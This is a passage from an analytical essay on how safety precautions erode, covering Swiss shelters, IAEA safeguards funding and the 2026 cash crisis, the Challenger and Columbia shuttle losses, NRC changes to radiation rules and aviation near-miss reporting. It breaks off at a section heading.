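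Two other differences may help explain why shelters had more support in these three countries than in America. None of the three had nuclear weapons or belonged to a nuclear-armed alliance during the Cold War, so shelters didn't compete with a deterrent of their own. They were also less likely than the United States to be the main target of a nuclear attack, and had more reason to worry about conventional bombing or fallout from a war between others. A basement with thick walls and filtered air is plainly useful against both, so it was easier for a Swiss homeowner to believe a shelter would work than for someone in Manhattan. Swiss shelters still have to withstand conventional weapons landing nearby.

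Four countries are too few to separate these explanations. Perceived threat best explains when Sweden cut and rebuilt its civil defence, while building rules and a believable purpose fit the Swiss case better. The Swiss rules are now becoming harder to sustain, because equipment from the building boom is wearing out and public budgets are covering more of the cost. Renovating the command posts and other facilities used by the civil defence services will cost about 220 million francs over 15 years from 2027, according to BABS's *Mise en œuvre du concept concernant les ouvrages de protection* (2025). To pay for it, the federal government plans to raise yearly spending from 9 million francs to 15 million by 2029. Cantons have to renovate public shelters with the fees they have collected from builders, and those that have already spent the fees on something else must use their ordinary budgets.

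## Nuclear safeguards: fixed budgets and growing work

Nuclear safeguards have had much wider support than American civil defence, which lost its funding partly because so many people doubted that it could work. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nearly every country has accepted them by treaty, but for about forty years the governments that fund the Agency have kept its budget close to flat while giving it far more to inspect.

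### How inspectors reach a conclusion

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must put all its nuclear material under safeguards. In 2022 the Agency worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 188 countries, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024). The process goes roughly like this:

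1. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it, such as the cylinders of uranium at a fuel plant.
2. Inspectors visit, count the containers, weigh them and measure how enriched the uranium is, meaning how much of it is the isotope that can fuel a bomb. They compare the results with the plant's records and the country's declaration.
3. Between visits, cameras watch the material, and seals show whether anyone has tampered with it.
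4. Laboratories test samples from nuclear sites for traces of work that the country didn't declare, while analysts study satellite images and technical journals.
5. The Agency draws a conclusion about each country for that year.

For 2022, the Agency concluded that all nuclear material in 74 countries had stayed in peaceful use, after finding no sign of hidden material or activities. For another 106, it could draw that conclusion only about the material they had declared. The remaining eight were the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed it. Safeguards in these eight countries cover only particular sites or materials.

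All members pay for this through the Agency's regular budget, according to their ability to pay. The 2022 budget was $417.9 million, of which $160.6 million went to safeguards. The rest paid for work such as nuclear safety and helping poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. The United States contributed $105 million, about a quarter of the total.

This is very little by the standards of security spending. Findlay's *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (2016) cites a calculation that the whole Agency cost about as much in 2011 as a single F-22 fighter jet.

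### Forty years of zero growth

In 1964 the largest contributors to United Nations bodies formed the Geneva Group, which tries to hold down their costs. In the 1980s it began to impose zero real growth, which lets budgets rise only with inflation (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*). That rule has applied to the IAEA in most years since 1985. Some other UN bodies later had to accept zero nominal growth, which allows no increase at all. The IAEA avoided this for longer, but its latest budgets also follow the stricter rule.

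Meanwhile the Agency's work grew, partly because the treaty succeeded in attracting more countries, and each one brought new obligations. Most of the figures below come from Findlay.

| | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget after inflation | Flat in most years, with increases of about 18% in total | 1985–2016 |
| Member countries | From 166 to more than 180 | 2015–2026 |
| Facilities under safeguards | More than tripled | About 25 years |
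| Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium under safeguards | Six times as much | The same 25 years |
| Additional Protocols (agreements that allow wider inspections) in force | From 1 to 127 | 1997–2015 |
| Yearly cost of inspections in Iran | From €3.1 million to €12.5 million | 2009–2014 |

The 18% combines the real increases that Findlay lists, the largest of which was 10%, spread over 2004 to 2007. If the budget grew by 18% while the number of facilities tripled, the money available per facility fell to

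1.18 / 3 ≈ 39%

of its original level. This is only a rough guide. The periods don't match exactly, and a small research reactor counts as one facility just as a large enrichment plant does. Remote cameras have also replaced some visits. But the inspectorate didn't grow with the task. Findlay reported that it had stayed at around 250 people for several years. Carlson and Tilemann put the number at 800 in 2026, which may include analysts and other safeguards staff, so it probably doesn't mean that the inspectorate has tripled.

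Zero nominal growth wears a budget down much faster. If prices rise by 3% a year and the budget stays the same in cash, after ten years it can buy

1 / 1.03^10 ≈ 0.74

of what it bought at the start, a loss of about 26%. Inflation ate into the American pandemic grants in the same way.

A loss like this is hard to reverse. It takes away up to 3% a year, but making up for ten years of 3% losses would require a 34% increase all at once. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the Agency until 2009, asked for 22% in 2007 and warned that tight budgets were eroding its safeguards. The 35-country Board of Governors refused even 4.6% for the next year and approved 2.8% to cover rising prices. Two later requests for 11% led to real increases of 2.7% and about 2%. Findlay thinks the Agency was partly to blame because it made large requests during a financial crisis and gave little evidence to support them.

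Policy drift shifts the burden of persuasion from governments that want a cut to those that oppose it. Under zero nominal growth, the budget falls in real terms without anyone having to propose a cut, and a government that wants to prevent this has to persuade the others. Few try very hard. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), the European Union complained that a series of zero-growth budgets amounted to "real cuts" and that the Agency could not sustain them without harming its work, but it still supported the next one "in the spirit of consensus".

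The Agency has coped partly by postponing work that could wait. For years it let its laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, become outdated and fall short of its own safety and security recommendations. Its 2016–2017 budget had no money to continue replacing 200 to 250 old surveillance cameras, which would have cost about €7 million. It spent around 0.6% of its budget on staff training, compared with about 1% at many other UN organizations. This kind of damage can build up for a long time without showing in yearly reports, as Swiss shelter owners are finding with their 40-year-old filters.

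### Relying on voluntary contributions

Members that consider a programme vital can pay extra for it. In 2022 the safeguards programme received $27.4 million in voluntary cash, about 15% of its total cash funding. Some of this paid for 35 specialists and 24 junior staff. Members also help in kind. For example, Australian laboratories analyse samples, and Germany trains inspectors to work at enrichment plants. The United States pays a quarter of the Agency's regular budget, but its compulsory and voluntary cash contributions together made up about 36% of the overall budget.

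This money has probably prevented a good deal of harm, but it's a poor substitute for a regular budget:

- Donors often earmark it, so their interests can displace the priorities that members agreed on together.
- It rises and falls much more from year to year. Findlay found that the Agency lost many good candidates because it could offer only one-year contracts for jobs funded this way.
- Raising and managing it takes staff time, for which nobody provides extra money.
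- A few rich donors may gain too much influence over an inspectorate that other countries need to see as neutral.

Agency policy doesn't allow voluntary contributions to pay inspectors' salaries, as WTTL noted in its coverage of GAO's findings. The rule guards against undue influence, but it makes the shortage worse because donors can pay for a better camera or a visiting expert but not for more inspectors, whose number depends on the regular budget.

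Voluntary funding also tends to go to whatever is in the news. After Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, the Agency needed an estimated €9.2 million a year to verify Iran's compliance. It had been using voluntary funds to monitor an earlier, interim deal, and that August it warned that these would run out by the end of September. Findlay expected donors to provide the money, since they cared a lot about the agreement. He worried more that once Iran had complied for a while and attention had moved elsewhere, members might expect the Agency to absorb the cost in its regular budget. By 2017 the Agency's head, Yukiya Amano, wanted a 2.1% increase in that budget, which the Southeast Missourian reported to be about €370 million. He warned that the Agency couldn't carry out the inspections in Iran unless members raised it.

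### The cash crisis of 2026

Even an adequate budget helps only if members pay. Under IAEA rules, each contribution is due at the start of the year or thirty days after the Agency requests it, whichever is later, but many members pay late. The only penalty is the loss of a country's vote once it is more than two years behind. This discourages default but does little to prevent a six-month delay.

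Late payment had already brought the Agency close to running out of cash in September 2023. Members owed more than €200 million, and 44% of them were in arrears. Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the Board that in a month he might not be able to pay salaries, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. He knew of only one similar episode, in 1995.

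Two years later, in November 2025, Grossi reported another serious cash shortage, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). In June 2026 he warned that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of those with the largest bills, had not yet paid for the year, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

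Carlson and Tilemann put most of the blame on the United States and China, which together account for 45% of the budget and increasingly pay late. (That is their share of the yearly bill, which may differ from the amount they owed in June.) A simple calculation shows why two countries can cause so much trouble. Suppose they pay nothing in a given year and everyone else pays in full. The Agency then has enough for

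0.55 × 12 = 6.6 months,

which takes it to about 19 July. Its staff have proposed a larger reserve fund, equal to one-twelfth of the regular budget. A full reserve of that size would carry it for another month. It would cover ordinary delays, but it couldn't make up for either of the two biggest contributors if they stopped paying for a whole year.

The Agency did not shut down in August. UN News' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that it opened its yearly General Conference in Vienna on 14 September. It is unclear whose payments kept it running, or how much work it had to put off. Carlson and Tilemann still described the crisis as ongoing a few days before the conference.

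Safeguards can lose money because of a wider quarrel over the UN, even if nobody has become less worried about nuclear weapons, so the arrears should not be taken as evidence that governments value nuclear inspections less. The United States and China have also been behind on their payments to the UN itself, by $2.04 billion and $429 million respectively, according to figures the UN presented to its members. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that in November the organization that polices the ban on chemical weapons was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of American arrears, and was considering a pause in destroying banned munitions in Syria. Washington may even hold back money from work that it says it values. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points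 out that the State Department had described two of these verification agencies as directly advancing American security.

### How Iraq's secret programme led to stronger inspections

The most important reform of safeguards came after their worst failure, when inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. They discovered it only in 1991, after the Gulf War. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and the Agency had been inspecting its declared sites. But safeguards at the time focused on checking declared material, so a country could pass its inspections while working on a bomb elsewhere.

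Partly in response, the Agency developed the Additional Protocol, which countries began to adopt in 1997. A country that accepts it must report more about its nuclear and related activities and let inspectors into more places, including some where they want to rule out undeclared work. The Agency can draw its broad yearly conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, only for countries with a protocol in force.

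Iraq was a near miss, since it hadn't finished a bomb when its hidden nuclear programme was discovered. The programme came to light because Iraq had lost a war over Kuwait, so inspectors could hardly claim the discovery as a success of the existing system. The case also showed that inspection reports would have looked much the same with or without a hidden programme. The long run of clean reports before 1991 was therefore weaker evidence that safeguards worked than it had seemed.

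Countries can choose whether to accept the protocol, and in 2022 about a quarter of those with comprehensive safeguards agreements, 46 in all, still had no protocol in force. The new powers also made inspections more expensive, but members didn't agree to the one-off 10% budget increase until 2003, twelve years after the discovery in Iraq. The Agency got relatively little money from its crisis, but the legal powers have lasted, perhaps because governments don't have to renew them every year.

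### Losing access in Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Grossi told the Board that September that inspections had stopped completely (IAEA, 2025). He had just signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume them. By November inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had spared, according to a later IAEA statement (2025). They stopped all work in the country again in February 2026 because of renewed fighting, but in June they managed a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant.

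Inspectors had not been back to any of the bombed sites. The Agency had therefore lost track of the nuclear material there, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, Grossi explained in an IAEA statement (2026). Inspectors could once account for this material using their own measurements, seals and cameras. After a long gap, they would have to find and measure it again, and might never establish everything that had happened to it in between.

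The position had hardly changed by November. Bushehr was still the only place where inspectors had worked in the previous quarter, and Iran cited security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*. Grossi said that without information and access the Agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted no uranium, as Azernews' *Grossi* (2026) reports. The Agency cannot check whether Iran has done so.

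Inspectors lost access because of a war and then because Iran wouldn't let them back into the damaged sites. More money would not have prevented this. In 2014 Iran was already the Agency's second most expensive country to inspect, after Japan, and donors had paid extra for the work. Inspectors would still be shut out if China and the United States paid everything they owed, and an agreement with Iran would not get the Agency's bills paid. International inspections need both money and consent, and so would any attempt to verify limits on AI across borders.

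The two problems can still make each other worse. If Iran reopened its sites, the Agency would suddenly need experienced people, and Findlay noted that it recruits slowly and tends to take its best inspectors from other work. Preparing for such a return also costs money. In 2014 the Agency spent €957,000 on North Korea, where it had no inspections to do, mostly to be ready in case the country let inspectors back in. A member looking for savings could easily mistake this spending for waste.

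The loss of access in Iran is almost the opposite of policy drift. Within a few days, the Agency lost its ability to detect a violation at the bombed sites, even though the legal duty to accept safeguards remains and the Agency's overall budget didn't collapse.

### What the budget limits achieved

Governments that favour zero growth can point to a good record. The inspection system has lasted more than six decades. A UN panel in 2004 called the Agency "an extraordinary bargain", and two years later the White House budget office gave it full marks for value. UN auditors found that tight budgets had encouraged the Agency to plan better and look for savings. Amano, for instance, asked each department to cut 5% from its budget and then compete for the money with proposals for new projects. Administration's share of the budget shrank over the decade to 2015, largely because of such savings.

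Researchers at an American national laboratory took a similar view in 2012. They thought zero real growth was unsustainable in the long run, but declined to recommend a larger regular budget until the Agency had finished reforms that might close the gap. Canada and Japan also argued that the Agency should deal with its remaining inefficiencies first.

The Agency expected to save money by inspecting less intensively in countries that had earned the broad conclusion. It probably did, but its auditor found that it couldn't demonstrate the savings with hard figures. According to a separate American study in 2010, the Agency's responsibilities would soon outgrow its resources unless members paid more.

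Efficiency savings also run out, but a permanent budget rule continues to require them. Once an organization has cancelled its unnecessary trips, the rule begins to cut into useful work, and outsiders may not notice for years. The laboratories at Seibersdorf are good evidence of this, because members eventually had to pay for new ones. They are also evidence that drift is reversible. In 2013 the Agency opened a laboratory for analysing nuclear material, on time and within budget, after it had set out a specific need and members had agreed to special funding.

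Unlike most precautions, safeguards also produce a visible result. Every year governments receive a conclusion about each country under safeguards, and when the Agency can't reach one, as in Iran, the failure is international news. This gives diplomats a concrete reason to keep paying, at least for the few countries that worry them. The conclusions are less useful for judging whether the budget is adequate. A poorly funded inspectorate might give a country with a hidden programme the same clean report as a well-funded one would, and members couldn't tell the difference until somebody found the programme.

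The Agency's other work also helps keep members interested. In 2014 it gave technical help to around 131 countries, 82% of its membership. A government that has no reactor, and doesn't particularly fear its neighbours' reactors, may still value the Agency's help in treating cancer. But these programmes compete with safeguards for money. Safeguards was the only major programme not listed among the priorities in the Agency's 2016–2017 budget.

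### How much nuclear restraint is due to safeguards

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15, 20 or 25 by the 1970s. Safeguards explain only part of the difference. Many countries had a powerful ally that promised to defend them, some gave up their plans under foreign pressure, and others found a bomb too expensive or never wanted one.

Most of the yearly conclusions are weak evidence about whether inspections restrain governments. In 2022, the Agency had suspended some of its usual checks for 99 countries because they had so little nuclear material and no nuclear facilities. These countries could not build a bomb quickly even without inspectors. That leaves about 81 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements where inspections might plausibly have changed a government's decision, and probably only a few of those governments were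 ever seriously tempted to build a bomb.

Comparing countries with full safeguards to those without would also be misleading. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty and built weapons, but they probably stayed out because they wanted to keep that option. North Korea joined, then renounced its safeguards agreement and tested a bomb. Governments with the strongest reasons to build weapons are the least likely to accept or tolerate thorough inspections, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what inspections achieve elsewhere.

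The best argument for safeguards is that they influence undecided governments. A secret programme is less attractive if inspectors might expose it before it succeeds. Safeguards can also reassure a government that its neighbours aren't building weapons, which gives it less reason to start its own programme. Iraq shows that the risk of exposure before 1991 was too low to deter a determined government. North Korea shows that exposure isn't enough if nobody is able and willing to stop the programme. Reassurance may matter more than the risk of exposure, but it's harder to observe because a government that never felt it needed a bomb has no reason to explain why.

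Safeguards don't need much of the credit to be worth their price. Suppose that each additional country with nuclear weapons raises the yearly chance of a nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points, and that such a war would do $10 trillion of damage. (Both numbers are invented.) Having one fewer nuclear-armed country is then worth an average of $10 billion a year. Safeguards cost about $188 million in 2022, including voluntary cash, so they would pay for themselves if they lowered the expected number of nuclear-armed countries by

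$188 million / $10 billion ≈ 0.02.

This is equivalent to a one-in-fifty chance that, without safeguards, one more country would have nuclear weapons today. That seems a low threshold, and the inspections probably meet it even if alliances and foreign pressure were the main reasons more countries didn't build weapons. The calculation is less helpful for deciding whether to raise the budget, because extra inspectors can achieve little in the countries of most concern unless those countries let them in.

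## How safety margins shrink inside organizations and regulators

Governments that held the nuclear inspectorate's budget flat did so knowingly. A precaution can also weaken while its rules and funding stay in place, because the people who run it come to accept more risk than they intended. NASA, the American space agency, lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts largely in this way. Regulators sometimes relax a safety margin on purpose, as the United States has been doing with nuclear power since 2025, and they may be right to. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a margin is shrinking by choice or by accident, since in both cases the people in charge can point to a long record without accidents.

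### How NASA came to accept burnt seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. Each booster consisted of segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986, gas burned through a joint on one of Challenger's boosters. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Engineers had known for years that the seals were getting damaged, so it is tempting to conclude that managers knew the danger and gambled. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people at NASA had mostly followed the agency's procedures and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly. Her name for what went wrong was normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat repeated departures from its own safety standard as acceptable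 because nothing has gone wrong. With the O-rings it went roughly like this:

1. **An unexpected result.** The designers didn't expect hot gas to damage the rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten about 0.05 inches into one of them.
2. **A judgment that the damage was tolerable.** Engineers reported the problem and studied it. Laboratory tests suggested that a ring could lose almost 0.1 inches and still seal, and there was a second ring behind it. They also tried fixes such as a heat-resistant putty, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts.
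3. **A successful flight.** The shuttle flew again and came back, which engineers and managers took as evidence that their analysis was right.
4. **A new baseline.** At the next review they compared any new damage with the damage they had already accepted. Under the original design, any erosion was a fault. Now only unusually bad erosion was.

On a flight in April 1985, gas burned 0.17 inches into a ring in a booster's nozzle joint and damaged the backup ring, but NASA kept flying. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan, who called the whole process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

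The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised NASA to wait because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight. They suspected that cold stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, but had little data to prove it. After years of accepting erosion of the rings, NASA's managers wanted proof that launching was unsafe, and the company's managers overruled their engineers.

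The successful flights were much weaker evidence than they seemed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers gave figures nearer 1 in 100. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. If the engineers were right, the chance of that was

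0.99^24 ≈ 0.79,

and if management was right it was almost 1. The clean record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely on management's figure, which is hardly any reason to prefer it. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. The burnt rings were better evidence than the safe landings, because they showed that the engineers didn't fully understand the joint.

Vaughan's account explains accidents better than it predicts them. In *System Effects*, where she compares Challenger with the later loss of Columbia, she points out that shuttles came back from every mission with anomalies in many parts. Because anomalies were normal, O-ring erosion didn't stand out as a danger signal until after Challenger was lost. NASA could not have grounded the fleet for each anomaly, but it could have compared each one with the original design standard, which would at least have shown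 managers how far they had moved from it.

### What investigators found after Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, set up a new safety office at headquarters and didn't fly a shuttle for more than two and a half years. It lost Columbia 87 missions after Challenger. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and made a hole in the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing seven more people.

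NASA came to accept foam loss much as it had accepted the O-ring problem. Under the design requirements, no debris was supposed to hit the shuttle, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions for which NASA had usable pictures. Since the shuttle always came back, staff began to treat the damage as a maintenance job. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank struck a booster, and managers let the next two missions launch before anyone had finished investigating. While Columbia was in orbit on the second of these missions, engineers asked for satellite pictures of its wing, and managers refused.

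The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had failed to speak up and that "a pattern of acceptance prevailed throughout the organization". The 1986 reforms had created a safety office, but safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. "It didn't get fixed last time," board member Steven Wallace said in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*.

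Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the comparison isn't an independent test of her theory. The facts about foam don't depend on that theory, though. Money also mattered more in Columbia's case than the phrase "normalization of deviance" suggests. The shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade, and the board doubted that Congress and the White House had paid enough to run it safely.

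The board warned that the memory of Columbia would make NASA scrupulous for a time, but that this care would again fade. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without another loss before retiring it in 2011. It had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. Even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68%, so we can't tell from this record whether the second round of reforms worked better than the first.

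### How people judge a lucky escape

Experiments suggest that the mistake isn't peculiar to NASA. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate an imaginary manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Short of time, the manager had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Each participant read one of three endings:

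- The spacecraft worked.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in a position that saved the mission.
- The flaw caused a problem and the mission failed.

The manager made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and rated both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed.

In further experiments, participants had to decide for themselves whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive. Its members seem to have felt safer, though they had no reason to think the odds had improved.

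In a near miss, something goes wrong that could have destroyed the equipment, but the equipment survives. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested people's responses to near misses in scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. When the description made clear that disaster had almost happened, this effect went away and people became more willing to protect themselves.

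These choices were hypothetical, and participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly. But the pattern fits what happened with the O-rings, and the finding about descriptions suggests a simple improvement. An engineer who reports that gas burned most of the way through a seal is more likely to be heard than one who reports that the seal held.

### Loosening on purpose: American nuclear regulation

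Regulators sometimes explicitly decide to accept more risk, in writing and with reasons, which NASA's managers never did when the chance of losing a crew rose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses America's commercial reactors and sets radiation rules for power plants, hospitals and laboratories. President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), directed it to revise its regulations wholesale.

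Under the order, the NRC must decide within 18 months whether to license a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one can keep running. It must also cut staff, though the teams that license new reactors may grow. And it must reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to the minimum the law requires. Trump wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

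The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. In March it said that it was on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September it had put off more than a dozen of them until 2027, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) records. The delayed rules include a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought might be the most consequential in a generation. The main rules that the NRC announced this autumn are mostly about speed:

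- Companies can now support an application with test data from reactors that the Energy or War departments have tried out. They still have to explain any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
- Hearings at which opponents contest a licence often used to take years. The NRC now aims to complete most of them in about a year and the simplest in six months. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that the standards for getting a licence stay the same.
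- The advisory committee will concentrate on new designs and other matters that are important for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

Trump also told the NRC to reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation. American rules rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra unit of dose adds the same cancer risk, however small the total. Under this model, even doses below the legal limit carry some risk, so the rules also require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA.

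In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the model and drop ALARA. It found no scientific consensus that any dose is completely safe, and cited research suggesting that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (a unit of radiation dose). The proposal would generally keep the current limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for members of the public, with case-by-case exceptions.

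Below the dose limits, plants would follow fixed steps, according to Zhang (2026) in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. They would have to train workers who might get more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor each worker who might get more than 0.5. They could decline further protection if it cost too much, and the proposal uses $5,200 per person-rem as an example. One person-rem is 1 rem to one person, or 0.1 rem to each of ten people.

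### Whether the old margins were too wide

The NRC's complaint about ALARA is almost the reverse of Vaughan's about NASA. The principle calls only for reasonable reductions in radiation dose, but the NRC says people gradually came to expect plants to use any available method, however little it achieved. This is easy to believe, because inspectors can penalize a plant for doing too little, but it faces no penalty for doing too much. Plants commonly spend more per unit of dose avoided than the NRC's own benchmark value.

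Excessive caution can also hurt people directly. Kathryn Higley, who heads a radiation protection council chartered by Congress, gave an example in an interview for *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026). A worker who wears a respirator and full protective gear to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could be worse than the radiation. Trump argues in his order that a country that builds fewer reactors burns other fuels, which pollute. He notes that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Regulation is only part of the reason. Demand for electricity also slowed, and several projects ran far over budget.

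Critics reply that the NRC could fix how plants apply ALARA without abolishing it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told McDermott that the principle already allows plants to weigh costs. The NRC said much the same in 2021, when it rejected petitions to drop ALARA. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the agency only to clarify what "reasonable" meant, though she was open to persuasion.

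The more worrying objection is that past doses are weak evidence of what will happen without ALARA. The NRC expects industry practice to keep doses far below the limits, but that practice developed under ALARA. The international commission on radiation protection recommends that workers average no more than 2 rem a year, and the NRC earlier decided against matching this partly because workers already received less. Higley thinks the United States may need to adopt the lower limit if ALARA goes.

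The NRC's own figures give a rough idea of the stakes. It expects the change to save industry $9.53 million a year and regulators another $0.95 million. At $5,200 per person-rem, the savings outweigh the harm as long as total exposure rises by less than

$10.48 million / $5,200 ≈ 2,000 person-rem a year.

Under the linear model, that much radiation causes about one cancer death, so the proposal is unlikely to do great harm if the NRC's estimates are even roughly right. It also looks unlikely to transform the industry, because the savings are tiny for a country with more than 90 power reactors. The estimate leaves out some benefits the NRC couldn't quantify, and supporters would say the main one is faster construction.

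Nobody will be able to check these predictions by counting cancers, so if plants do let doses rise, the increase will be visible only in the dose records. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, and under the linear model a dose of 1 rem adds roughly 0.05 percentage points to that risk. To detect a difference that small, researchers would have to compare about ten million exposed people with ten million otherwise identical people who weren't exposed.

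Unlike NASA, though, the NRC stated what it wanted to give up and why, the public had 45 days to respond, and a later commission can put ALARA back. Companies that rewrite their published AI safety policies also leave a record, so outsiders can compare the old and new versions. But the Energy Department rewrote its own ALARA rules last year without a public rulemaking process, Zhang reports. A smaller staff, faster hearings and a narrower advisory committee also leave fewer people with the time and standing to notice if practice later slips below the new rules, which could matter more than the change in radiation standards.

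### Staying alert when accidents are rare

In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley began studying organizations that seemed to avoid the decline that Vaughan later described. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant, and called them high-reliability organizations. People there looked for small failures and treated them as signs of larger problems. They also let whoever knew most about a problem decide, whatever that person's rank. In one often-told story, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the planes in the air to land elsewhere while the crew searched. The next day they held a ceremony to thank the sailor.

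This is good evidence that slippage isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show how common such organizations are, because the researchers chose ones that already had good records. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied how the American military had handled nuclear weapons, where the safety record also seemed excellent, and found a long series of close calls. Carriers also have an advantage over most other organizations, because their crews land planes every day and soon see the results of a careless habit.

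Commercial aviation collects reports of near misses from across the industry. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes confidentially. NASA runs it, because pilots might not confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. Analysts remove the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, unless they involve a crime or an accident. People have sent in more than two million reports.

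The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates crashes. It doesn't write the rules for airlines, so it has less reason to defend them, and it often criticizes the FAA in public.

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying per flight between 1968 and 1977, and a 1 in 13.7 million chance between 2018 and 2022. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. Better engines, cockpit instruments and training explain much of the improvement, and nobody knows how much the reports contributed. But airlines and regulators have kept paying for these measures for decades as crashes became rarer, the opposite of what happened with the shuttle.

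Even this system can miss a warning in its own records. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people in the deadliest American airline crash since 2001. Investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport were within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data, but it restricted helicopter flights there only after the crash.

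## Commitments that lasted for decades and what held them in place

Airlines and their regulators kept paying for safety as crashes became rarer, and some governments have maintained costly precautions for just as long. The United States kept a very large military for four decades without fighting the Soviet Union directly. The Netherlands still pays heavily for flood defences more than 70 years after its last great flood, and Finland has been collecting money to bury its nuclear waste since the 1980s. These countries relied on different arrangements, most of which have failed somewhere else.

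### How long laws and programmes survive

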